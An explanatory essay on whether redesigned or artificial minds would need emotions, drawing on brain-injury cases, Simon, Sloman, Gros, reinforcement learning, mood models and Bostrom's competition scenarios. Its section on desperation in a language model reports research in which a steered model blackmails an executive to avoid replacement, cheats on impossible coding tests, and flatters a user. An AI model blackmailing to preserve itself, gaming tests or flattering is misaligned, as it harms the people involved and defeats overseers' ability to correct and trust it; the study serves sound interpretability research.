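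So human fear does not depend on the amygdala alone. An engineer who removed an upload's amygdala to make it fearless might find that it still felt fear when something went wrong inside it. SM's case also can't show how a person would live with no fear at all, since she evidently has some. Yandell notes in *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear* that people with amygdala damage may not feel frightened even by life-threatening trauma. A person can reach middle age like that, at least in a society with railings and other people to shout warnings, but living alone would be riskier.

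### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants less fear, and some opponents of suffering hold her up as an example. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her without naming her. She came to the attention of doctors in Inverness at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. She told them she had never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The researchers describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic, and she has a husband and two children.

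Cameron has a common gene variant and a rare deletion of nearby DNA, which together seem to weaken an enzyme called FAAH. The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than other people's.

The clearest harms come from her lack of pain. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed the injury, and one of her hips had degenerated severely without bothering her. She also forgets words in mid-sentence and loses her keys. Blocking the same enzyme impairs short-term memory in animals, so these lapses shouldn't be attributed to her calm. A later study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, found that the activity of several other genes had changed as well, so she differs from an ordinary person in more than her lack of anxiety.

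Elliot's life fell apart and Cameron's did not, although both lacked a good deal of negative emotion. One difference is that Elliot lost his positive reactions too, while Cameron still enjoys things; very hot chillies give her a "pleasant glow". Another is that Elliot's brain had relied on emotional signals for more than thirty years when he lost them, whereas Cameron has had her genes from birth and could have learned other ways to stay out of trouble. One case of each kind is not enough to tell which difference matters more.

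Cameron's scores also do not show that she cannot be sad. A depression questionnaire covers symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep over the previous couple of weeks, so a healthy person in a good month might score zero and still be heartbroken at a funeral.

### What sadness does

Sadness is the hardest emotion to prove useful, because nobody has found a patient who has lost only sadness. The most developed idea is that it helps people give up goals they can no longer reach.

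Giving up does seem useful. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* explains that people who let go of a hopeless goal avoid repeated failure and have more time and energy for other things. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (2025) found that people who disengage make less progress on the old goal, and that both letting go and taking up new goals are associated with greater wellbeing.

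It is harder to tell whether sadness makes people give up a goal. *Regoaling* describes a plausible sequence in parents who learn that their child has an incurable illness. At first, their distress may make them try harder to find a cure. If nothing works, the distress can become overwhelming, and some parents then accept that they won't find a cure and turn to another goal, such as keeping the child comfortable. But this is a model of how parents might change their goals, and it doesn't separate sadness from fear or despair. In the model, the same distress also first strengthens the parents' commitment to a goal and later weakens it.

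*Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* (2016) found that depressed people reported giving up unattainable goals more readily than people who had never been depressed, which the researchers had not expected. They were also slower to take up new ones. This fits the idea that low mood makes it easier to let go of goals. But depression is not ordinary sadness, and giving up easily might itself lead to depression. An experiment that made people more or less sad after a real setback and compared how soon they moved on would be more convincing.

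Even if sadness does make goals easier to give up, people may give up the wrong ones. They often can't tell whether a goal is out of reach, and *You have to let go sometimes*, a 2022 review, concludes that researchers still need to work out when letting go is the better choice. Even a mind that knew its chances precisely would need some way to act on that knowledge, which the patients who kept drawing from decks they knew were bad lacked.

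### Brains like ours and other minds

The cases of Elliot and patients like him suggest that removing all emotion from a human brain would be dangerous. An upload that lost its ventromedial prefrontal cortex would probably have the same sort of trouble however fast it ran, because Elliot did not lack intelligence. The danger seems greatest in personal and social decisions. Lakritz (2009), in *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error*, points out that some kinds of cool reasoning survive frontal injuries, so a civilisation without emotion might be able to do mathematics but be unable to choose its friends.

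The evidence supports much weaker conclusions about minds with a different design. Cutting a car's hydraulic line makes its brakes fail, but that doesn't show that all brakes need hydraulics, since a bicycle's can work with a cable. Damasio suspects that evolution took a system for basic survival, which steered animals towards food and away from predators, and reused it for more intellectual decisions. If he is right, human planning may depend on bodily feelings largely because those feelings were there first. A designer who started from scratch would not have to build on them.

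Injuries are also crude experiments, because a tumour destroys tissue that may do several jobs. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex might produce emotional reactions and also, separately, compare the values of different options. If so, Elliot's failures would show only that a mind needs to compare values, which hardly anyone disputes. This is a reason for caution when someone such as the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever uses a case like this to think about machines.

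The happier cases call for the same caution, because the patients who bet so steadily on the coin had grown up with working emotions, and Cameron still has many of hers. These cases can't show that a mind could do without emotion from the beginning. Elliot's case does suggest that minds in general need more than facts, logic and a long list of options. They also need something that makes one option matter more than another, and that stops a person from spending the whole afternoon on a filing system.

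## Would a redesigned or artificial mind need anything like emotions?

Elliot's case can't show what a differently designed mind would need. Several researchers have approached that question by listing the problems faced by any agent with several goals and limited time, then asking what could solve them. Some concluded that the solution would look a lot like emotion. Critics reply that ordinary software can solve the same problems without anything worth calling an emotion.

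### An interrupt system

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967) sought to explain human behaviour, but his argument applies to any mind that can attend to only a few things at once. Such a mind can pursue many goals by queueing them, but it then needs rules for when to stop working on each one. Simon's rules include stopping when the result is good enough, when time runs out ("impatience") and when a set of methods has failed ("discouragement").

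A queue works well in a safe place. But imagine a robot on a space station that is repairing an antenna and plans to recharge its battery afterwards. If the hull starts to leak, the robot can't put the leak third in the queue. Simon argued that a mind in an unpredictable world therefore needs an interrupt system, which has to do two things:

- keep watching for urgent problems while the main work continues
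- stop the main work and put a new goal in its place

He thought that much of what we call emotional behaviour comes from this system. A sudden noise, a bodily need or an alarming memory can trigger it. He treated the pounding heart and the feeling of fear as further effects of the interruption, and largely left them aside.

This describes fear well, but sadness and love less well. Psychologists say one function of sadness is to make people give up hopeless goals. Simon's "discouragement" does the same, but he counted it as an ordinary stopping rule, which a program could follow by counting failed attempts. Love can last for decades while interrupting very little. Simon called emotion a mixed bag, and doubted that his theory covered experiences like being moved by music.

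Simon also expected emotion to fade as a mind learned. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, whereas a skilled cyclist can talk while steering. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict how they will respond. If that is right, a posthuman who understood its surroundings well would have fewer emotional episodes than we do. Its dealings with other posthumans might be an exception. Simon pointed out that other people are the most active and unpredictable part of a human's environment, and a posthuman's equals could be just as hard for it to predict.

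### A by-product of intelligence

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied this line of thought to machines. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs an alarm that can redirect the rest of its mind. Because the alarm has to be quick, it can't examine each situation carefully, so it will sometimes go off at the wrong moment or keep going off when the robot needs to concentrate. One process in the robot can then disturb another, much as worry disturbs a person who is trying to work.

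Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman (2004) complained in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that they had misread it. The robot needs the alarm, but not the disturbed states that the alarm makes possible. Similarly, a computer that runs several programs at once risks freezing when two of them are each waiting for the other to finish, but it doesn't need to freeze in order to work.

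Sloman thinks much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "emotion". If it covers every preference and motive, an intelligent agent needs emotions, because without preferences it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. If it covers only states in which one part of a mind disrupts another, intelligence doesn't require emotions, and they often interfere with it. A functional emotion falls between these definitions, because it changes what a mind attends to, wants and does but doesn't have to be disruptive.

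Sloman's account has more room for grief and love than Simon's. He describes grief as a long-lasting disposition that mostly stays in the background, surfacing when something reminds the mourner of the dead person or when other demands on their attention ease. He thinks family love is largely dispositional too. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) develops the related idea that motives differ in "insistence", their power to get past a filter that protects the mind's limited attention. A posthuman might be able to adjust that filter, and so finish an urgent task without thinking about a dead friend while remaining disposed to grieve later.

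In *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) said that to feel emotions a system would also have to monitor itself, and that nausea or being startled would require a body or a simulation of one. But he thought a mind with hardly any body could be excited about a mathematical discovery and then sorrowful when the proof failed.

### Gros's hyper-emotional minds

Claudius Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, made the stronger claim that Sloman rejects. Gros, a theoretical physicist, argued that emotions may be a necessary condition for any general intelligence. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

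1. At any moment a mind has to choose one course of action from an enormous number.
2. In principle, it could have a single formula for everything it cares about and work out which action serves that formula best.
3. In practice it can't, because it knows only a tiny fraction of the facts, and the work of predicting the future grows too fast for any computer.
4. So it has to pursue simpler, temporary goals, and something has to select them.
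5. In humans, emotions do the selecting.

Gros gives the example of a chess game. You try to win against a rival, but you may try to lose to your young daughter without her noticing. He thinks your emotions determine which goal you pursue.

Gros connects this with how brains work. Neurons pass signals quickly along particular paths, but the brain also releases chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which spread slowly through large regions and change how they operate. These chemicals can put an animal into a focused state, in which it sticks to one task, or a curious one, in which it is easily distracted and learns about its surroundings. An animal that only slept and foraged would need very few such states, fewer than one that does many things. Gros suggests, as an amusing speculation, that minds more capable than ours might need even more of them than we do, which would make superhuman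 intelligences "hyper-emotional".

Gros is explicitly not discussing how emotions feel, so by a hyper-emotional mind he means one with many modes of operation, not necessarily one with intense feelings. This also makes his prediction compatible with Simon's, although the two seem to conflict. An airline pilot has trained responses to dozens of emergencies but is calm on nearly every flight. A posthuman might likewise have a much larger range of emotional states than a human and spend less time in the urgent ones.

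The weak point is step 5. Even if a mind must use temporary goals, something other than emotion might select them. IAI's *A puzzle about emotional robots* similarly suggests that a robot with many options might need emotion to stop it from deliberating forever. But a timer that carries out Simon's impatience rule would also stop it.

Gros also found it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait without emotion in a corner until its boss called. Today's AI models do something like this, since they can work on a huge range of subjects but do nothing until someone gives them a task. Most of them don't choose their own long-term goals, the problem that interested Gros, but their abilities became very broad before anybody had solved it.

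### Emotions as value functions

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, gives a more exact version of the idea that emotions guide choice. Often the reward comes only at the end of a long task, and it is hard to tell which of the earlier steps were mistakes. One remedy is a value function, *V*, which estimates how much reward the system can expect from a given situation onward. After each step, the system calculates a prediction error:

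δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the old situation, *s*′ is the new one and *r* is any reward that came with the step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. δ is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse.

Suppose a chess player gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing for losing, and doesn't discount future rewards, so γ is 1. She overlooks a threat and loses a knight, and the value of her position falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The game isn't over, so *r* is 0 and the error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. This error lets her learn from the mistake at once, without waiting to see whether she loses the game, and her sinking feeling as the knight comes off the board seems to do the same.

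Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions to value functions in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. When Patel asked what the machine-learning equivalent of emotions would be, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing". He added that the analogy was not great, because value functions then had only a small role in training AI models. More specifically, he suggested that evolution built in emotions that adjust the human value function, and that people may need them to act effectively.

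Sutskever also thinks emotions are useful because their simplicity lets them work in many conditions, whereas a more complicated guide may excel only in the conditions it developed for. This would explain why emotions we share with other mammals still serve us fairly well in cities. They sometimes go wrong, and his example was hunger, if that counts as an emotion, which misleads people who are surrounded by food.

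*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises another part of the interview. Patel asked how engineers could build a machine that learns the way a teenager learns to drive, and Sutskever began by saying that the teenager has a value function. The post objects that this doesn't explain how to build one. That is a fair complaint about the engineering, but it doesn't show that the comparison with emotions is wrong.

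A bigger problem with the comparison is that a value function produces a single number, while emotions differ in more than how good or bad they are. A value function might assign 0.2 both to the situation of an agent in danger and to that of an agent that has just lost something, but fear would make the first agent escape, and sadness might make the second give up. Love fits even less well. If a stranger could supply all the rewards that someone now gets from a friend, replacing the friend with the stranger would leave the value unchanged, but most people who love a friend would not regard the two as interchangeable. A value function is at best a model of valence, the positive or negative side of an emotion.

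Sutskever also conceded that anything a system can do with a value function, it can do without one, only more slowly.

### Mood as momentum

Moods seem harder to justify than emotions, because they spill over onto things unrelated to their cause. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that this spillover is useful. On their theory, mood summarises recent prediction errors, so a good mood means things have lately turned out better than expected.

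One example is an animal that feeds from many fruit trees. If it learns about each tree separately, it has to visit all of them to find out that a rainy spring has improved the whole crop. With moods it can learn faster. Several pleasant surprises in a row put the animal in a good mood, which makes the next tree's fruit seem even better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations of that tree more than it otherwise would.

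Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, set out equations for an earlier version of the model, which show how this works. Suppose the animal expects 0.5 kg of fruit from each tree, and every tree now has 0.8 kg. At each tree:

- The amount the animal perceives is the real amount multiplied by 2 to the power of its mood, so a mood of zero has no effect.
- Its expectation for that tree moves halfway towards the amount it perceives.
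- Its mood moves halfway towards the latest real surprise, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

(The twos and halves are arbitrary choices for this example. The full model also keeps mood between −1 and 1, which makes little difference here.)

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Fruit perceived (kg) | New expectation (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
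| Fourth | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Without moods, the animal would expect 0.65 kg from every tree after one visit. With moods, it expects 0.73 kg from the fourth tree, which is much closer to the actual 0.8 kg. But the mood can last too long. If the animal goes straight back to the fourth tree, the fruit seems like 0.97 kg and its expectation rises to 0.85 kg. That is too high, so the same 0.8 kg will disappoint it on the next visit.

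Low mood works the same way in reverse. When food is getting scarcer, it quickly lowers an animal's expectations, so the animal can change its behaviour before winter. Sadness, or at least a sad mood, can therefore be useful even when there is no particular goal to let go of. But if a low mood makes ordinary events seem worse than they are, each one is a new disappointment that lowers the mood further. Eldar and colleagues think that loops like this may contribute to depression and bipolar disorder.

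Some of the evidence is good. In a smartphone experiment with 18,420 participants, happiness depended on whether people were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won in total. In a smaller experiment, people won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune between two rounds of slot machines. Among those who described their moods as unstable, the winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, even though both sets had similar odds.

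Other results complicate the theory. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports that happiness during its task depended on the information people needed for learning, and that the size of the reward made no difference. That still connects mood with learning, but not quite as the fruit-tree model does. Lavín and colleagues found that low mood went with less confidence and more exploration, which would fit Gros's focused and curious states. However, they had only 22 participants, and they calculated mood from the model instead of asking people how they felt.

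### The case for a formula

Bostrom has suggested that a more advanced motivation system might use an explicit utility function and have nothing that works quite like pleasure and pain. The suggestion is attractive because evolution couldn't give animals such a function. A mouse can't understand reproductive success, so natural selection gave it hunger, lust and fear, which usually lead it to act in ways that help it reproduce. A designer could write the goal into a machine directly, and the machine could choose the actions it expected to achieve that goal.

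Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of superhuman AI, similarly argue that chess programs win without any drive to win. A good program defends its king, sets traps and plays on in bad positions. A human who played like that would probably be determined, and perhaps anxious, but the program only searches for moves that lead to a win. Determination keeps a tired human looking for good moves, and the program doesn't need it because it never gets tired.

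The same argument extends to the other functions in this section. A laptop interrupts other work to save files when its battery is nearly empty, and nobody thinks it is afraid. Operating systems set priorities among hundreds of tasks. Engineers routinely write programs that lower the learning rate as training goes on. If each of these jobs has an ordinary technical solution, a designer could presumably combine the solutions without building any emotions.

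This is a strong argument against the idea that a mind has to *feel* something to act well. It is weaker against functional emotions. A utility function specifies what counts as success, but an agent usually can't work out from it what to do next. In chess, the whole formula might be 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. No program can calculate from the opening position which move leads to a win, so programs use value functions to estimate how good each position is. An agent with Bostrom's formula would therefore still need something like a value function.

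Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, spends more time on a move when its estimate of the position is falling. This is a very limited kind of appraisal that changes how the program uses its resources. Few people would call it worry, but it has appeared in a program designed only to win.

Chess is also an easy case because it has one goal, fixed rules and an opponent who has to wait for its turn. Simon's argument was about agents with many goals in a world that doesn't wait. Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* that even a neutral, rational goal will conflict with others if it lasts long enough. A mind that carries out long projects has to defend them against competing interests, and he thought this would probably produce what we call emotional reactions. Of the arguments here, this one comes closest to explaining why an artificial mind might have something like love, since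 love also keeps people committed to someone when other interests pull them away, but it applies equally to commitments that don't involve a person, such as finishing a bridge.

### What more computing power would change

More computing power doesn't remove the need for estimates, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With five options at each decision, a mind that compared every plan would need about two million times as much computing power to look nine decisions further ahead.

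Greater speed and more parallel parts would reduce the need for some interruptions. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would have more than 16 minutes of thinking time in each second. It could notice a falling rock, finish its current thought and then consider what to do. A mind with many parallel parts could also assign one of them to each danger without interrupting the others. But a spaceship with a thousand minds on board can still fly in only one direction at a time, and Simon argued that parts that depend on one another need a coordinator, which can do only one thing at a time.

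Speed would be less helpful against other fast minds. To a rival that thinks equally quickly, a second is also 16 minutes.

A more powerful mind could also do these jobs differently. Eldar and colleagues describe mood as a shortcut that lets an animal respond to a general change in its world without working out the cause. A more capable mind could estimate the effect of the rain directly and raise its expectations for all the trees at once. It would not need to perceive 0.8 kg of fruit as 0.96 kg, and it would avoid the later disappointment.

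The main question is whether a redesigned or artificial mind would keep the functions of an emotion together in one state. In a frightened person, a single state directs attention, sets goals and adjusts the speed of learning. An engineer could divide these functions among separate programs, each with its own information. The resulting mind would perform all the functions of fear, but no single state in it would count as a functional emotion.

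Separate programs doing the work of emotions could conflict. If the hull is leaking, one might keep a robot working on the antenna while another sends it to the leak. A single signal that reaches every part of the robot is a simple way to make them all respond quickly and in the same way. The case for something like emotion is therefore strongest in emergencies, when there is little time and every part has to act together. It is weaker for sadness, since a mind that has lost something usually has time to adjust its goals and expectations one by one. It hardly applies to love, because an emergency signal might explain why a mind rushes to help somebody but not why that person is irreplaceable.

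### Desperation in a language model

These arguments are about what a mind would need, but there is now also some direct evidence about what one kind of artificial mind has. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions.

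The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers recorded the activity inside the model as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them one pattern of activity for "afraid", another for "loving" and so on.

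The patterns respond to the meaning of a situation. In one test, a user cheerfully said that they had taken some Tylenol, that their pain was gone and that they wanted more. The "terrified" pattern was much stronger when the dose was 8,000 mg, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000 mg, although only one digit in the message had changed.

The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering, to test whether the patterns affect what the model does. They first had it choose between pairs of activities, such as helping someone with a task or formatting a table, and gave each activity a rating like a chess player's. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. By the usual formula, the model would then choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it had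 previously liked equally. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. The patterns therefore do roughly what Damasio thought gut feelings do, which is to make some options more attractive than others.

The best-known experiment used a fictional office. The model played an email assistant called Alex, which learned from company emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Moderate steering changed this a great deal:

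| Pattern | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

Other emotions had less obvious effects. A little extra anger led to more blackmail, but with a lot of it the assistant told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with. Weakening nervousness also led to more blackmail. The assistant became confident and expressed few moral doubts, which counts against the assumption that a mind would behave better with less fear. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

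Desperation also made the model cheat more often. The researchers gave it seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It could either admit this or find a trick to pass the tests. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they strongly weakened "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly strengthened it. In one example, the model's written reasoning seemed calm and showed no sign of desperation.

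Changing the strength of "loving" also changed how the model responded to a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Normally, it disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the idea. It called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to go on when "loving" was strengthened, and disagreed more bluntly when "loving" was weakened. In a wider set of conversations, steering towards warmth made the model more likely to flatter people, while steering away from it made the model harsher.

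These patterns are good candidates for functional emotions as this report defines them. They reflect how good or bad a situation is, and they change what the model prefers and does. But they differ from human emotions in at least two ways. The model uses the same patterns for its own role, for the user and for characters in stories. The patterns also seem to follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a human's sadness can last all day. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood inside the model, although it can reread the earlier conversation and produce a similar response, which may partly serve the same purpose as a mood.

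The study doesn't show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so repeatedly. The blackmail result comes from an early version of the model, because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues also mention earlier work by Wu and others that found similarly organised emotion patterns in other models, and a study by Soligo and others of expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models.

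These patterns are limited evidence about posthumans, mainly because they came from human writing. The model learned to predict that writing, and it is hard to predict what a desperate character will do without some representation of desperation. Later training turned the model into an assistant, which strengthened the patterns for gloomy and reflective states and weakened those for playful and spiteful ones, but the basic set was already there. So Claude may have functional emotions because humans have them, and not because an intelligent agent needs them. Better evidence would come from a system that had never learned from humans and had to manage many goals in a dangerous, changing world. If researchers found a state in it that took over its attention, goals and actions whenever something threatened it, Simon's argument would look much stronger.

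## Would competition between advanced minds remove feeling?

A civilisation could lose its feelings without anyone deciding to remove them, even if almost all its members treasured them. Suppose one upload in a million stops caring about music and friends, and the time it saves lets it make 1% more copies of itself in each generation than the others. If the copies inherit the change, they will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so a generation might last a day, and this would take less than four years.

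In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala compares this kind of loss to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, they had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because the virus no longer needed to do things like make a protein coat.

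The comparison works only if feelings are as useless to advanced minds as a protein coat was to Spiegelman's RNA, which only had to copy itself. Advanced minds would also have to trade, defend themselves and choose partners, and some feelings might help with that.

### Uploads that hire out their minds

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explains why competition among uploads could be harsh. Incomes have risen over the last two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Human populations grow slowly because people want few children and children take years to grow up. A population of uploads might double within days, and no economy could keep up. Incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the hardware they ran on, and an upload that spent time on anything but work could then be outcompeted.

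In one of Bostrom's scenarios, engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan its goals and run its personal life. Bostrom compares uploads that still do these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient and eventually lose out. The result could be a rich and inventive economy in which nobody is conscious.

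Bostrom admits that this might not work. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, in which case whole minds of roughly human size would remain the most efficient unit. He also points to the economics of firms, which employ people partly because finding, hiring and checking outside suppliers is expensive. A mind might keep its functions together for the same reason. The scenario also assumes that a network of modules would not itself be conscious. Most people assume the same of companies and countries, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

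In Bostrom's other scenario the workers stay conscious, but the most successful ones do only dull, intense, repetitive work. Humans evolved to enjoy love, jokes, games and friendship because these helped our ancestors reproduce, but they may not help an upload earn a living.

### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He distinguishes two ways other agents could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while the others multiplied. If a billion of them survived in a population that grew to a trillion, they would be 0.1% of it.

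Bostrom considers both outcomes disastrous, because unfeeling agents would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. But the outcomes differ in whether the civilisation has any place for love, since a billion people who love one another would still be a great many people, even in a population of a trillion.

Unfeeling variants would be hard to prevent. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes in copies, but learning, growth and new combinations of modules could still change a mind unpredictably. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

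Bostrom argues that a single country or planet could not keep up these subsidies for long, because they would make it less productive than rivals without them, and the rivals would gradually overtake it. Its leaders might see this coming and drop the subsidies first. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top and no outside competitors, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. He accepts that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Sotala expects any attempt to create one to fail.

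Bostrom says he isn't predicting either scenario, and that we have no strong reason to think evolution would or wouldn't go that way by default. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing things we value.

### The most productive mood

Competition might also keep feelings but change which ones are common. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines investors who own emulated workers and can adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. The workers' living conditions would then be a poor guide to how they felt, since a worker with no holidays might be blissful if bliss increased output.

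Bostrom doesn't know which mood would be best for work. He suggests that cheerfulness may have spread among humans partly because it showed that people were healthy and doing well, which made them popular. Owners who only wanted the work done might prefer workers who were sullenly or anxiously determined to avoid mistakes. But he says it is perfectly possible that the best state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", in which case the economy could be close to paradise for its workers.

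The steering experiments on Claude are weak evidence that anxious workers would be less useful, because increasing the model's desperation made it cheat more. But reducing its nervousness also made it behave worse, so the most useful worker might not be fearless either.

### Why love might pay

The economist Robert Frank (1987) gives a reason to think that competition could favour strong feelings. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, he points out that blushing can expose a liar, but that people known to blush are easier to trust. Many valuable arrangements require someone to act later in a way that will no longer be in their interest. A person whose feelings will make them do so anyway can enter arrangements that someone who only calculates their own interest cannot.

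Suppose two minds, Ana and Ben, are thinking of starting a project together:

- Working alone, each would earn 50.
- The project would pay each of them 100, but each must first spend 30 learning to work with the other, which leaves 70.
- Halfway through, there is a 25% chance that Ana gets an outside offer of 110 to replace her 100, and a 25% chance that Ben does. They never both get one.
- If one of them leaves, the other earns nothing and has still spent the 30.

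Ana's average earnings depend on what each of them would do if an offer came:

| | Ben would stay | Ben would leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana would stay** | 70 | 45 |
| **Ana would leave** | 72.5 | 47.5 |

If both would leave for an offer, Ana earns 70 half the time, 80 when she gets the offer and −30 when Ben does, which averages 47.5. That is less than she could earn alone, so two calculating minds that understand each other will never start the project. If they love each other enough to refuse the offers, they will start the project and earn 70 each, though Ana gives up 10 whenever she turns one down.

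The table also shows that Ana earns 2.5 more if she is the kind of mind that leaves, whatever Ben would do. So if Ben can't tell real love from an imitation, the imitators do best, and they will spread until nobody dares to start a project. Hirshleifer (1993) argues more generally in *The Affections and the Passions* that emotional agents can survive alongside self-interested ones only if their emotions bring them material gains as well as good feelings. Love brings those material gains in this example only if others can recognise it.

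Humans are fairly good at detecting faked emotion, though not perfect. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) describes an arms race, first proposed by the biologist Robert Trivers, between people who fake sympathy or guilt and people who look for signs of faking. Once people can detect fakes well enough, actually feeling an emotion becomes the most convincing way to show it.

Anger makes threats credible, much as love makes promises credible. If a thief takes something worth 10 and it would cost 30 to pursue him, a calculating victim will let him go, and the thief knows it. A victim known to fly into a rage is a worse target. According to Prospect, Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* opens with Hatfields massacring McCoys. Such revenge may do nothing for the people who carry it out, but a reputation for it can keep enemies away. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*,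 adds that guilt holds people back from cheating when they would gain from it.

This theory gives little reason to expect fear to survive. Pinker notes that suicide bombers are almost impossible to stop, because threats don't deter people who don't care what happens to them. A mind that visibly feared destruction would be easy to extort, so a contest of threats could favour minds that felt little fear or could hide it. The theory offers modest support at best for sadness. If Ana knows she would grieve for Ben, she has one more reason to stay, but this helps only if the grief would be real and Ben can see that it would be.

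Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, criticise Frank's theory for depending on constrained maximisation, the idea that a rational agent can choose to keep its bargains with others who would keep theirs. One objection to this idea is that an agent still free to choose will take a better offer when it arrives, while an agent that isn't free has not made a rational choice to stay. Human love partly avoids this problem because people can't switch it off at will. A posthuman that could delete its love for a partner when a better offer came would have lost what made its promise credible.

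### Looking inside instead

Bostrom raises a different difficulty, which is that advanced minds might hire auditors to inspect one another directly, much as banks already prefer to see a borrower's accounts rather than an expensive watch. Inspection could use far fewer resources than displays of emotion and be just as hard to fake. If an auditor can confirm that Ana's program contains a rule against leaving, Ben doesn't need her love as assurance that she will stay.

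In the example, suppose love takes up attention that would otherwise have earned each mind 3, and an inspection reduces each mind's earnings by 1. Two minds with a verified rule then earn 69 each, while two lovers earn 67 each, or 66 if they also need an inspection. They probably would need one, because a designed mind could presumably fake signs of love such as blushing. If an inspection reduced earnings by 5 and love needed none, the lovers would earn more.

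Inspection may well be risky, because an auditor could steal a mind's secrets or a complete copy of it. The economist Robin Hanson suggests a way round this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book of forecasts about emulated humans, or "ems". Two ems could put copies of themselves into a sealed "safe", let the copies talk freely, and allow only a single yes or no to come out. But proving that a complicated mind will still be loyal in a thousand years is harder than checking a fact, and finding a pattern for desperation in Claude falls far short of such proof.

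A fixed rule can also be a poor substitute for love. A rule with no exceptions would keep Ana with Ben even if he turned cruel, while exceptions would give her excuses to leave. Human love deals with this, imperfectly, by responding to how the other person behaves. A rule that did the same, by tracking what happened to Ben and adjusting Ana's attention and motives, would be close to a functional emotion. Inspection therefore threatens the feeling of love more than its function, since competitors would see only that Ana stayed.

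Mind-scanning could also help feeling minds survive. Bostrom imagines a war over resources in which agents use it to prove that they have joined an alliance permanently. Some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance early on. Its other members could never betray them, so they would be safe however inefficient they were.

### Hanson's emulated workers

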